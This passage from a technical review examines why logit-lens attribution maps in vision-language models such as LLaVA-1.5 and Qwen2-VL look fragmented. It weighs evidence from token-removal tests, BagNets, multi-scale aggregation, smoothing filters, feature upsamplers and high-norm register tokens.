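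*LatentLens* (2026) suggests why the last layers might be worse. A language model learns to predict the next word, so a late vector may point towards what would follow a description of the patch rather than the description itself. For one token that clearly represented a couch, the logit lens produced "potato", presumably from "couch potato". The study's own method finds pieces of text whose internal vectors are closest to the visual token's. For a patch of a church tower, it found phrases such as "large tower with clocks" at every layer, while the logit lens gave a few interpretable words only at a late layer. So a token can hold information about the whole object and still get a low score for the object's name.

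### The same count on other models

Neo and colleagues repeated their count on Qwen2-VL-2B with 253 photos. Only 6.5 per cent of tokens decoded to the right class in the best layer (on average, layer 25.1 of 29). A difference in patch coverage can hardly explain the drop from 23.7 per cent in LLaVA-1.5. In a COCO photo of 640 by 480 pixels, a Qwen2-VL token covers a square 28 pixels wide, while a LLaVA-1.5 token covers one 20 pixels wide if the software crops the photo to a square, or 27 if it pads it.

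The two models' attribution maps are also much closer in quality than these counts suggest. Liang and colleagues measured an Obj-IoU of 23.17 for the plain logit readout on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 21.23 on Qwen2-VL-2B. If gaps mainly came from tokens that decode to other words, Qwen's maps should cover far less of the object. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different photos and layers, but a more than threefold difference in decoding should still have had a noticeable effect on the scores.

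*Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5-7B on a driving scene with a real bus. It compared the model's original visual tokens with versions it had refined to represent objects better. The refined tokens gave stronger and more spatially coherent evidence for "bus". Refining a token changes its vector but doesn't enlarge the square of the photo it came from, so small patches don't necessarily lead to poor coherence. This too is a single example, chosen to illustrate the paper's own method.

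Decoded words don't show which information the model uses. To find that out, Neo and colleagues removed tokens and checked whether the model could still name the object.

### Evidence beyond the object's edge

The test used simple COCO photos, each with a small object that was the only one of its kind and covered 2 to 4 per cent of the image. It included a photo only if LLaVA-1.5 named the object correctly and stopped doing so when noise covered the object's pixels. This excluded photos in which the model could guess the object from its surroundings. The test then replaced selected visual tokens with an average vector just before the language model received them, leaving the pixels unchanged.

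The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that became wrong. LLaVA-Phi is a related model with a different language model. The numbers in brackets are the average numbers of tokens removed from LLaVA-1.5.

| Tokens removed | LLaVA-1.5, descriptions | LLaVA-1.5, questions | LLaVA-Phi, descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33.33 | 33.33 | 47.46 |
| Object and immediate neighbours (33.4) | 71.79 | 86.67 | 82.89 |
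| Object and two rings of neighbours (60) | 76.92 | 92.22 | 89.56 |
| Highest by Integrated Gradients (40) | 48.72 | 50.00 | 61.49 |
| Random (40) | 2.44 | 0.00 | 8.51 |

When all the tokens on an object were removed, LLaVA-1.5 still named the object in two thirds of its descriptions. Removing the immediate neighbours as well, about 21 more tokens, raised the failure rate from 33.33 to 71.79 per cent. Removing 40 random tokens did almost no damage, so the number of missing tokens can't explain this increase. Removing the next ring of about 27 tokens added only five more points. Most of the useful information outside the object was therefore within one cell of its edge.

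The filter makes this result more informative because it kept only photos on which the model failed when noise covered the object's pixels. On those same photos, the model usually succeeded when the pixels were left intact and the object's tokens were replaced with an average vector. The simplest explanation is that the encoder had already copied information about the object into neighbouring tokens. However, patches containing only a sliver of the object might not have counted as object tokens, in which case some of the object itself remained in the "neighbours". The noise might also have misled the model rather than just removing information, as the average vector does.

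The LLaVA-1.5 figures for descriptions also seem to come from about 39 photos, far fewer than the 4,318 that passed the filters. Except for the random-token figures, they are all multiples of 1/39. For example, 71.79 per cent is 28 out of 39, and 33.33 per cent is 13 out of 39. The LLaVA-Phi percentages fit a sample of 1,140 and show the same jump when the neighbours are removed, so the pattern seems reliable.

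A separate experiment kept all the tokens but blocked the final position, where LLaVA-1.5 predicts its next word, from attending to some of them. Blocking attention to the object's tokens in every layer reduced performance on a set of 100 questions to 82% of its original level. Also blocking the immediately neighbouring tokens reduced it to 67%, and blocking a second ring did not reduce it further (68%). So the neighbours also matter when the model retrieves information about the object.

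Removing the tokens just outside the object did more harm than it should have if each token held only what was in its own square. This implies that tokens around the object also hold evidence about it, which is more consistent with the loose, oversized blobs in the maps of artworks than with gaps. Context can also create stray peaks. In a photo of several apples, Neo and colleagues found number words on background tokens, perhaps because the model had counted the apples. Removing these tokens didn't change the model's description. A map for such a number word would have bright cells in the background that contributed nothing to the answer.

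### Classifiers that really do have small receptive fields

All of these tokens could contain information from the whole image. The best example of a model with a strictly limited receptive field is the older BagNet, introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019). It is a ResNet-50 with most of its three-by-three filters replaced by one-by-one filters, which can't combine neighbouring positions. A BagNet scores each small square of an image for every class, then averages the scores over the image. Brendel and Bethge built versions with squares 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide for images 224 pixels wide. The 9-pixel version is the closest match to LLaVA-1.5, because its squares and LLaVA-1.5's patches are both about 4 per cent of the image's width.

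Small squares contained plenty of information about the class. With 17-pixel squares, the correct class was among the model's top five guesses for 80.5 per cent of ImageNet photos, which made it about as accurate as AlexNet, the network that popularised deep learning for images in 2012. With 33-pixel squares, the figure was 87.6 per cent. A few informative squares can dominate the average, so these results don't show that every square was informative.

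Brendel and Bethge describe most of the evidence in their maps as lying along object outlines and on distinctive details, such as an animal's eyes or legs. Strictly local evidence can therefore leave the plain interior of an object dark, as Liang and colleagues' first explanation requires. The maps largely ignored backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer, but they also had stray peaks of the shop-window kind. The edges of green cucumber slices counted as evidence for "Granny Smith" apples, and fingers counted as evidence for a tench, because people tend to hold this fish up for photographs.

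Widening the receptive field made the BagNets behave more like an ordinary network, but it didn't make their maps better at identifying the parts of an image that an ordinary network relies on. Brendel and Bethge used each BagNet's map to choose 100 squares, each 8 pixels wide, then masked those squares and gave the images to other classifiers. The last three columns below show the average probability that each classifier still assigned to its leading class. A lower number means that the masked squares mattered more to that classifier.

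| Width of BagNet's field | Correlation with VGG-16's class scores | Left in VGG-16 | Left in ResNet-50 | Left in DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.70 | 0.158 | 0.281 | 0.339 |
| 17 pixels | 0.79 | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.326 |
| 33 pixels | 0.88 | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.359 |

The 33-pixel maps did worst in all three columns, though the differences are small. The test may favour narrow fields, since a score based on a 33-pixel square doesn't show which 8-pixel part of it mattered. Even so, all three BagNets did better than Integrated Gradients, which left 0.250 in VGG-16 and 0.492 in ResNet-50 even though it is computed from the networks under test. A tiny receptive field therefore doesn't prevent a map from finding the parts of an image that matter.

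Findings about BagNets apply only partly to LLaVA or Qwen. A BagNet adds up its local scores to reach its answer, so a dark cell in its map contributed little to the class score. LLaVA does not add up the logit-lens scores of its visual tokens, and a dark cell in its map may still have supplied information through attention. A BagNet's local score also cannot depend on anything outside its receptive field, whereas a LLaVA token is influenced by other patches, though less than by its own. Older classifiers also vary in how much distant parts of an image interact: Brendel and Bethge found little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart in VGG-16, but more in deeper networks.

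### The revised diagnosis

Brendel and Bethge also criticized class activation mapping (CAM) in a way that anticipated the later version of Liang and colleagues' paper. They pointed out that CAM's features draw on the whole image, so it is unclear how a heat map of those features relates to the pixels underneath. The logit lens is a form of CAM and has the same problem.

In their August 2026 revision, Liang and colleagues attribute the fragmentation to what they call a readout mismatch, in which the logit lens assigns a token's whole score to that token's cell even if the evidence came from elsewhere. They no longer describe visual tokens as having too little context.

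The main results stayed the same when the diagnosis changed. In both versions, the full method has an F1-IoU of 44.45 on COCO Caption with Qwen2-VL-2B, against 39.10 for the Token Activation Map. On GranDf, another captioned dataset with object masks, the two scores are 37.20 and 30.83. The revision adds deletion and insertion tests, but those can't show why the original map had gaps. The choice between the diagnoses therefore depends on what is known about visual tokens, which supports the new one better.

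It does have a gap of its own. Mixing context into tokens should make neighbouring tokens more alike, which would make a map smoother. In a simplified model, a token's vector $z_i$ is a blend of content from its own patch, $u_i$, and context $c$ that it shares with its neighbours:

$$z_i = \alpha u_i + (1-\alpha)c$$

If $w$ is the target word's row of the vocabulary matrix, the difference between the scores of two neighbours is

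$$a_i - a_j = \alpha\, w \cdot (u_i - u_j)$$

The shared context cancels out of the difference between neighbouring patches. Suppose the wheel's own content scores 2 for "bus", the panel's scores 8 and the shared context scores 6. With no context ($\alpha = 1$), the map shows 2 beside 8. With an equal blend ($\alpha = 0.5$), it shows 4 beside 7, which halves the gap. Reading tokens separately preserves such differences but doesn't create them, so they must come from something that varies between neighbours. Local content is an obvious candidate, so this part of the 2025 explanation remains plausible. Another is the context each token has gathered, which can also differ between neighbours.

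The two diagnoses do make different predictions:

| Change or check | If tokens lack context | If the readout is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Give the tokens more context | Gaps shrink | Gaps may remain |
| Read the same vectors with a better method | Gaps remain | Gaps shrink |
| Look just outside the object | Little evidence for "bus" | Evidence for "bus" |
| Shift the grid by half a patch | Gaps stay on the wheels and windows | Gaps move |

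Neo and colleagues' removal test supports what the revised diagnosis says about evidence outside the object, and the examples in *LatentLens* support what it says about better readouts. The older diagnosis also has some support. When Wu and colleagues let image tokens attend to each other in both directions, a trained classifier identified the contents of SigLIP's patches more accurately, so those tokens had lacked some useful context. But the classifier is a different readout from the logit lens, and its accuracy doesn't show how many gaps a map would have.

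Shifting the grid would be the cleanest test. On LLaVA-1.5, this would mean moving the photo seven pixels sideways within its padding and remaking the map with the same model, readout and image size. Liang and colleagues' remedy averages maps from resized copies of the photo, which changes both the position of the grid and the area each token covers. An improvement from it is therefore compatible with either diagnosis.

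## Does combining several image scales repair the map?

One proposed remedy for fragmented maps is to average several maps made from resized copies of a photo. *Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) called this multi-scale explanation aggregation, and the paper's 2026 revision renamed it evidence recomposition. It raises the scores, but for words that name objects it adds only about one to three points of Obj-IoU on the two models with a full ablation. A simple noise filter adds about as much or more without extra runs of the model.

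### From several copies to one map

The procedure has five steps:

1. Resize the photo to 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 times its size.
2. If the model needs a fixed input size, as LLaVA-1.5 does, paste each reduced copy onto a blank background of that size.
3. Run the model on each copy and compute every visual token's logit-lens score for the same target word.
4. Stretch each map back to the size of the original photo, leaving out any padding.
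5. Put the maps on a common scale and average them.

As a formula, with $A^{(s)}$ for the map from copy $s$, $\alpha_s$ for its scale factor and $N$ for the normalisation:

$$A = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} N\big(\text{Resize}(A^{(s)}, 1/\alpha_s)\big)$$

The 2025 version of the formula leaves out $N$.

Patches stay the same size when the photo shrinks, so each one covers more of the photo. At scale 0.5, a 14-pixel patch covers a 28-pixel-wide square of the full-size photo, and an object that spanned 8 by 8 patches now spans 4 by 4. The patch borders can also fall in new places on the photo. The table shows how often this happens if the photo starts on a patch border.

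| Scale | Width covered by one patch, in full-size pixels | Size of the same object, in patches | Grid lines in new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28 | 4 by 4 | none |
| 0.75 | 18.7 | 6 by 6 | two in three |
| 1.0 | 14 | 8 by 8 | none |
| 1.25 | 11.2 | 10 by 10 | four in five |
| 1.5 | 9.3 | 12 by 12 | two in three |

On LLaVA, the half-size copy therefore removes every other grid line and adds no new ones. Qwen2-VL, however, rounds each side to a whole number of tokens. A photo 640 pixels wide becomes 23 tokens across and its half-size copy becomes 11, so most lines move.

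Liang and colleagues also tried taking the highest score at each place instead of the average. The two rules treat gaps and stray peaks differently. Suppose three places in the cat photo get these scores for "cat":

| Place | Scale 0.5 | Scale 0.75 | Scale 1.0 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's back | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.3 | 8 |
| Gap in the middle of the cat | 7 | 6 | 1 | 4.7 | 7 |
| Stray peak on the wall | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3.0 | 8 |

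The maximum fills the gap completely but leaves the stray peak at full strength. The mean partly fixes both defects, and a threshold of 4 would now separate the cat from the wall.

Researchers had used the same idea on image classifiers. *CAMERAS* (2021) fused activation maps and gradients from copies of an image at several scales. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes Augmented Grad-CAM, which combines coarse maps from transformed copies of an image into a finer map.

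### What aggregation adds to the scores

The ablation on COCO Caption covers Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Context subtraction, the other half of the method, removes what a word's map shares with the maps of earlier words.

| Components | Qwen Obj-IoU | Qwen Func-IoU | Qwen F1-IoU | LLaVA Obj-IoU | LLaVA Func-IoU | LLaVA F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 | 25.41 | 39.74 | 31.00 |
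| Aggregation (mean) | 25.81 | 63.21 | 36.65 | 27.59 | 48.88 | 35.27 |
| Aggregation (maximum) | 24.32 | 63.77 | 35.21 | 27.49 | 52.53 | 36.09 |
| Context subtraction | 27.07 | 91.43 | 41.78 | 28.04 | 85.15 | 42.19 |
| Subtraction and aggregation (mean) | 29.35 | 91.57 | 44.45 | 30.62 | 87.32 | 45.34 |
| Subtraction and aggregation (maximum) | 27.77 | 91.64 | 42.63 | 30.12 | 85.32 | 44.52 |

The baseline's scores on Qwen are the same as those Li and colleagues reported for the logit readout with their noise filter, so the gains in the table are improvements over the filtered readout, not the plain one.

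Aggregation alone raises Qwen's F1-IoU by 5.08 points, but most of this comes from function words like "the". Func-IoU rises by almost 20 points, while Obj-IoU rises by only 0.99. If Obj-IoU had stayed the same, F1-IoU would still have reached 35.64, achieving four fifths of the gain. So the map for an object word like "cat" improves much less than the rise in F1-IoU would suggest. LLaVA's gain is more balanced, with Obj-IoU up by 2.18 and Func-IoU by 9.14.

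Once context subtraction has cleaned up the function words, aggregation raises Obj-IoU more than Func-IoU. It adds 2.28 and 0.14 respectively on Qwen, and 2.58 and 2.17 on LLaVA. Even with both components, the maps overlap with the objects by only about 30 per cent. The higher IoU doesn't show that aggregation filled any gaps, since IoU can also rise when the edge of a map fits the object better.

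On Qwen, taking the highest score across scales raised Func-IoU slightly more than averaging did, even though it can't remove a stray peak. This is probably because Func-IoU takes its threshold from the nouns in the same image, so the score can improve when the noun maps get brighter, even if the map for "the" is no emptier.

Aggregation requires three passes through the model, but Liang and colleagues report that their full method takes only 1.20 times as long as the baseline. The model doesn't need to write a new caption for each copy, since the logit lens reads the visual tokens directly. On Qwen, the two reduced copies together also have only about 81 per cent as many visual tokens as the original. LLaVA doesn't get this reduction, because padding brings every copy back to 576 tokens.

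### Wider coverage or different grids?

The 2025 version attributed the gain to wider coverage. The revision attributes it to combining views with different patch grids, which gives more weight to evidence that reappears when the patches are in different positions. The published experiments don't separate the two explanations.

With both models, scores improved as the number of scales rose from one to four, and the best set was 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25. The enlarged copy at 1.25 helped even though its patches cover less of the photo, so wider coverage can't be the whole explanation. But the set 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5 did worse than 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, although both combine three grids. This suggests that reduced copies add something beyond a different grid. Reduced copies can also be too small. The set 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 has the widest coverage but also did worse, perhaps because an object 8 patches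 wide shrinks to 2 at the smallest scale.

Enlarged copies may also be harder for the models to process. Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, enlarged images by interpolation and tested several models, including LLaVA-1.5 and models from the Qwen2-VL family, on 1,000 image-question pairs. Some models answered more accurately at 1.5 times the original size and then got worse, while others got worse immediately. The poor result for scales 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5 may therefore reflect unfamiliar input sizes as much as narrow coverage.

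The LLaVA results on enlarged copies are also hard to interpret. LLaVA's input is 336 pixels wide, and a copy at scale 1.25 would be 420 pixels wide. For models with a fixed input size, Liang and colleagues' formula only pads copies, and padding can't make a larger picture fit. If the software shrank the copy back to 336 pixels, it would be almost identical to the original, which might be one reason LLaVA was less sensitive than Qwen to the range of scales. Liang and colleagues also attribute the difference to LLaVA's fixed resolution.

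Comparing the mean with the maximum doesn't settle the question either. If aggregation worked only by cancelling random noise, the maximum should do badly, because it keeps every stray peak. The maximum did lower Obj-IoU slightly on Qwen, but on LLaVA it raised Obj-IoU almost as much as the mean did and gave a better F1-IoU when used alone. The LLaVA result is easier to explain if the reduced copies supplied evidence missing from the original map. With context subtraction, the mean was better on both models.

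The largest gains came from InternVL2.5, which is evidence against wider coverage as the explanation. On its three sizes, the full method's Obj-IoU was 9.2 to 12.2 points higher than that of Li and colleagues' Token Activation Map, but on the Qwen2-VL and LLaVA models it was only 1.7 to 3.0 points higher. Li and colleagues fixed InternVL2.5's images at 448 pixels a side, so each of its merged tokens covers about 6.3 per cent of the image's width, compared with 4.2 per cent in LLaVA-1.5. If Liang and colleagues kept that setting, the model whose tokens already covered the most gained the most. This fits the revised explanation better, because a coarse grid has more to gain from being combined with other grids.

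These figures include both halves of the method, and the ablation doesn't cover InternVL. But on the two models it does cover, replacing Li and colleagues' context subtraction with the newer version changed Obj-IoU by at most 0.3 points, so most of InternVL's gain in Obj-IoU probably comes from aggregation.

### The missing control

Liang and colleagues don't report a control that shifts the grid while keeping the scale fixed. The closest experiment, in Ercan's *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026), is on a different task, in which vision transformers label every pixel of an image. The method runs the same image four times with the same coverage, placing the grid in its usual position, half a patch to the side, half a patch down, and half a patch in both directions. It then realigns the four outputs and averages them.

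On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, this raised the mean IoU from 52.90 to 53.53. Part of the gain came from averaging several runs of any kind, since four ordinary shifts by whole pixels reached 53.22. Using 16 grid positions instead of four raised the score only to 53.58. The method also improved the main score in every other setting Ercan tested, with gains of 0.76 to 1.39 points for labelling pixels. So the position of the grid has a small but measurable effect. A similar effect on attribution maps could account for a good part of the one to three points that aggregation adds to Obj-IoU on Qwen and LLaVA. But the comparison is loose, because Ercan's models had a component trained to label pixels and no language model.

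Ercan also found that the timing of the averaging matters. On a model trained on video-game scenes, averaging the patch vectors from the shifted grids before the encoder processed them lowered the mean IoU from 51.94 to 44.48, while averaging the model's outputs raised it to 52.76. Aggregation also takes place after the encoder, since it combines finished maps.

LLaVA would be convenient for the missing test because its half-size copy doubles the coverage without adding grid lines. Averaging the original map with the map from that copy would mainly test the effect of coverage, while averaging it with the map from a full-size copy shifted by seven pixels would test the effect of the grid. Both averages would use two maps, so neither would benefit from averaging more maps than the other. The half-size copy would still contain less detail and more padding than the shifted copy.

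Padding could also affect the result. When Schild and de Melo placed unchanged photos on a larger white canvas, accuracy fell by up to 10 per cent, although it hardly changed for models that accept images at their original size. Models did worse on photos in the top-left corner than on photos in the centre, even though the corner keeps the original patch borders for models that don't resize their input. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a photo's location affected the language model's internal vectors mainly in the later layers, and Liang and colleagues take their maps from the last layer. If the reduced copy is padded, its position might therefore change its map.

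### Smoothing the map directly

Li and colleagues' rank Gaussian filter changes the finished map and doesn't run the model again. It replaces each cell's score with a weighted average of the nine ranked scores in its three-by-three window. With the ranks numbered from 0 to 8, the median has rank 4, and the weight at rank $i$ is

$$G_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-4)^2}{2c^2}\right), \qquad c = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

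Here $\mu$ is the mean of the nine scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The result is close to the median when the scores are similar, because $c$ is small, but $c$ increases as the scores differ more, so more of the other scores count.

In Map A, for example, the window around the hole in the middle of the cat contains the scores 1, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8, so $c$ is about 0.32 and the hole's score rises from 1 to 7. An isolated peak of 8 surrounded by four 0s and four 1s has a $c$ of about 1.8, and the peak drops to about 0.7 when the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

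A plain median filter would also repair both defects, but it can erase small objects. If four cells in a window score 8 and the other five score 0, the median is 0, whereas the rank Gaussian filter gives about 2.6. Li and colleagues criticise the median filter for losing such weak responses and ordinary Gaussian blur for leaving too much noise.

They compared the filters on Qwen2-VL-2B with their own form of context subtraction switched on:

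| Filter | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.41 | 69.03 | 33.84 |
| Adaptive median | 25.48 | 68.20 | 37.10 |
| Median | 26.01 | 68.26 | 37.67 |
| Gaussian blur | 26.56 | 67.78 | 38.16 |
| Rank Gaussian | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.10 |

Ordinary blur achieves more than four fifths of the rank Gaussian filter's gain in Obj-IoU, so most of the benefit comes from smoothing in general. The filter's special weights add less than a point.

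The filter also compares well with aggregation. On Qwen, filtering the plain readout raised Obj-IoU by 3.59 points, and aggregation then added 0.99. On LLaVA, the score rose 2.24 points from the plain readout to the ablation's baseline, and aggregation added another 2.18. The order may favour the filter, because it was applied first, when there was more speckle to remove. Without a test of aggregation on unfiltered maps, it's unclear how much the two gains overlap.

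Smoothing only combines scores already in the map, so it can't add evidence about the word. A higher Obj-IoU after smoothing therefore doesn't show that the new map better reflects what the model used. *Diffusion-CAM* (2026) has since adapted the filter to multimodal models that generate text by diffusion, using a kernel that adjusts to feature statistics.

### Overlapping patches

Overlapping the patches also gives a finer grid. If the encoder cuts a new 14-pixel patch every 7 pixels, neighbouring patches share half their width. Each patch still covers the same area, but the grid becomes about twice as fine in each direction. On LLaVA's 336-pixel input, this would produce 47 by 47 tokens, or 2,209 instead of 576, and attention would compare about 15 times as many pairs of tokens.

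*FeatUp* (2024) and *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) tested overlapping patches on class activation maps from a vision transformer. Both introduce feature upsamplers, which turn an encoder's coarse features into finer ones. The table includes their results for enlarged images and for bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values.

Average Drop measures how much the classifier's confidence falls when the input contains only the regions the map highlights, so lower is better. Complexity measures how much of the image the map highlights. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three scores that reward a small drop, low complexity and coherence, so higher is better.

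| Method | Average Drop (*FeatUp*) | Average Drop (*JAFAR*) | Complexity (*JAFAR*) | ADCC (*JAFAR*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear interpolation | 10.24 | 19.0 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Overlapping patches | 11.48 | 19.8 | 54.2 | 65.3 |
| Enlarged image | 13.66 | 48.8 | 38.0 | 59.5 |
| *FeatUp* upsampler | 9.83 | 15.3 | 58.2 | 64.3 |
| *JAFAR* upsampler | not tested | 17.4 | 44.1 | 73.3 |

Overlapping patches had a slightly worse Average Drop than interpolation in both tests. Their better ADCC comes from highlighting less of the image. A finer grid with the same coverage therefore did little to improve these maps. But overlapping patches also give the encoder far more tokens than it saw in training, and *FeatUp* warns that they can distort the encoder's features. Ercan's shifted runs avoid this problem by keeping the number of tokens almost unchanged.

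Enlarging the image gave the worst Average Drop in both tests. *FeatUp* attributes such losses to receptive fields that cover less of the image. This explanation fits Liang and colleagues' poor results with the scales 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5, although the comparison is rough because Couairon and colleagues enlarged the image eightfold.

Developers can also build the overlap into a model during training. *Image Reconstruction using Enhanced Vision Transformer* (2023) uses shifted patch tokenization, which Lee and colleagues used to widen patch coverage. This technique keeps the number of tokens the same, but it can't repair the maps of a model already trained without it.

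### Learned upsampling

Encoders produce features on a grid 14 to 16 times coarser than the image, as *Upsample Anything* (2025) points out, and a feature upsampler tries to recover the missing detail. *FeatUp* does this by treating the grid as a puzzle. It makes many slightly altered copies of an image by padding, zooming, cropping and flipping, and collects the coarse features of each. It then looks for a single fine feature map $F$ that would reproduce all of them when altered in the same way and blurred down. Leaving out a term for uncertainty, it minimises

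$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \left\| f(t(x)) - D(t(F)) \right\|^2$$

where $x$ is the image, $t$ is one of the alterations in the set $T$, $f$ is the encoder and $D$ is the learned blurring step. This uses the same kind of information as aggregation, but it solves for the detail that would explain the differences between the copies instead of averaging those differences away. The version that fits a new network to each image also penalises total variation to prevent speckle, so some of its smoothness is built in.

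Couairon and colleagues' upsampler is faster because it learns a general rule from many images. For each point $p$ in the fine map, it compares the colours and textures of the photo with the coarse features and computes a set of weights $A_{pi}$ that add up to 1. The fine vector is then a weighted average of the coarse vectors $z_i$. If $w$ is the target word's row of the vocabulary matrix and $a_i$ the logit-lens score of token $i$, the score at that point is

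$$w \cdot \sum_i A_{pi} z_i = \sum_i A_{pi} a_i$$

For a logit-lens map, this kind of upsampling would therefore just smooth the scores, using the photo as a guide. No point could score higher than the highest-scoring token or lower than the lowest-scoring one. Suppose the wheel's token scores 3 for "bus" and the panel's scores 7. If the weights involve only these two tokens, every point on the wheel will score between 3 and 7.

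Couairon and colleagues tested their upsampler on CLIP by comparing each feature with the names of object classes, which is close to what the logit lens does. On the Pascal VOC dataset, the mean IoU was 24.13 with the coarse features in square blocks, 27.87 with bilinear interpolation, 32.27 with *FeatUp* and 35.70 with their upsampler. Doubling the image size gave 23.24.

Interpolation alone thus added 3.74 points, more than aggregation added to Obj-IoU on Qwen or LLaVA. Aggregation also stretches its maps to the size of the photo. A fair test would stretch the single-scale map in the same way, so that finer edges from stretching don't count as a benefit of using several scales.

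Two newer upsamplers, *AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) and *NAF* (Chambon, Couairon and colleagues, 2025), work on encoders they weren't trained for. Wimmer and colleagues note that weighting features from the entire image, as the *JAFAR* upsampler does, can let information leak in from distant objects. In an attribution map, such a leak could create a stray peak.

*AnchorUp* (2026) keeps a classical interpolation and learns only a correction to it. In its examples, the correction is concentrated on outlines, whiskers and fur and is flat over the background. This helps draw a cat's edge, but it may not help with a gap in the map inside a bus. A wheel has a clear outline and looks different from the panel next to it, so an upsampler guided by the photo might reshape a square gap to match the wheel instead of filling it.

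## Can too much context also make a map noisy?

Maps may also be fragmented because a visual token takes in too much of the image, so that its position no longer shows where its evidence came from. In the cat photo, a token on a blank piece of wall might hold a summary of the whole scene and score high for "cat". The map would then have a bright spot on the wall.

When neighbouring tokens share context, their scores become more alike, which makes small errors more visible. If the cat scores 6 points above the wall and the scores vary randomly by about 1 point, the cat stands out. If mixing context between tokens shrinks the difference to 0.6, the random variation hides it. Mixing can also be uneven, so that a few tokens absorb far more of the scene than their neighbours and show up as isolated peaks. Researchers have found both patterns in vision encoders.

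### Tokens that summarise the image

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) made the uneven pattern widely known. It described isolated bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2 that were absent from those of its predecessor, DINO. The spots came from tokens with unusually long vectors, or high norms. In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37 per cent had one above 150. These outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They mostly appeared in uniform background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

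Darcet and colleagues tested what information the tokens contained by training linear probes, which are simple models that predict one fact from a token's vector.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (accuracy, %) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Pixels of the token's own patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Class of the image, ImageNet (accuracy, %) | 65.8 | 69.0 |
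| Type of aircraft (accuracy, %) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Type of car (accuracy, %) | 10.8 | 85.2 |

High-norm tokens held less information than ordinary tokens about their own patches but much more about the subject of the photo. The difference was greatest for cars and aircraft, probably because a single patch rarely shows enough detail to tell one type from another.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that large encoders learn to recognise patches with little useful content and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. To give the encoders somewhere else to store this information, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch, and trained the encoders again. The encoders discard the registers at the end. With registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three encoders in the experiment, and the maps became smoother.

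Smoother maps helped some encoders more than others. On Pascal VOC 2007, a method that finds objects from an encoder's features improved its score from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the method's score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, even though the outliers were gone there too. The same could happen in vision-language models, many of which use encoders from the CLIP family.

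### What triggers them

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high-norm outlier tokens in OpenCLIP to a handful of neurons, the individual units in a layer's feed-forward network. The outliers appeared after the feed-forward step of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on them. Jiang and colleagues could move the outliers anywhere in the image, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart, by copying these neurons' highest activation to chosen patches and setting their activations to zero elsewhere.

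They could also move the outliers to an extra token outside the image, which has much the same effect as a register but requires no retraining. OpenCLIP's attention maps then matched object masks better, with mean IoU rising from 34.7 to 40.0, though the share of correctly labelled pixels fell slightly. Switching the neurons off did much more harm, reducing ImageNet accuracy by about 20 per cent. The encoder therefore needs these outliers, but they don't have to be on an image patch.

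Another of their experiments shows that turning a token into an outlier nearly erases the content of its patch. The experiment used attacks in which written words in a photo mislead CLIP about what the photo shows. Moving the outliers onto the words cut the attacks' success rate from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent, about the same as covering the words (7.6 per cent). If tokens on an object became outliers, they could leave a gap in the map.

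*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2023 experiments on more encoders. It confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model, but the next size down had bright spots in its attention maps where the tokens' norms were not unusually high. Small encoders could also have outliers, and the base-sized OpenCLIP had at least as many as a much larger version. In that base model, high-norm tokens predicted the image's class more accurately than ordinary ones (69.48 against 59.22 per cent) and reconstructed their patches less accurately, as in DINOv2. But they also predicted their exact position slightly more often (8.19 against 6.76 per cent), so the loss of local information is less clear-cut.

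The pattern also depends on the encoder's design. In Swin, which restricts attention to windows, high-norm tokens clustered on coherent regions instead of appearing as isolated dots. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder also uses windows in most layers, so the findings may not carry over to it.

In the examples in *SinkPruner* (2026), spikes in the encoder's attention consistently coincide with high-norm tokens, mostly in repetitive areas. The mismatch that Baxevanakis and colleagues found between norms and attention may therefore be limited to certain encoders. Baxevanakis and colleagues also leave open why training produces these outliers. The neurons that Jiang and colleagues found explain how a trained encoder creates them, but not why it learned to do so. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) tries to identify what the outliers store in CLIP with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a vector into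 simpler features.

### Attention sinks in the language model

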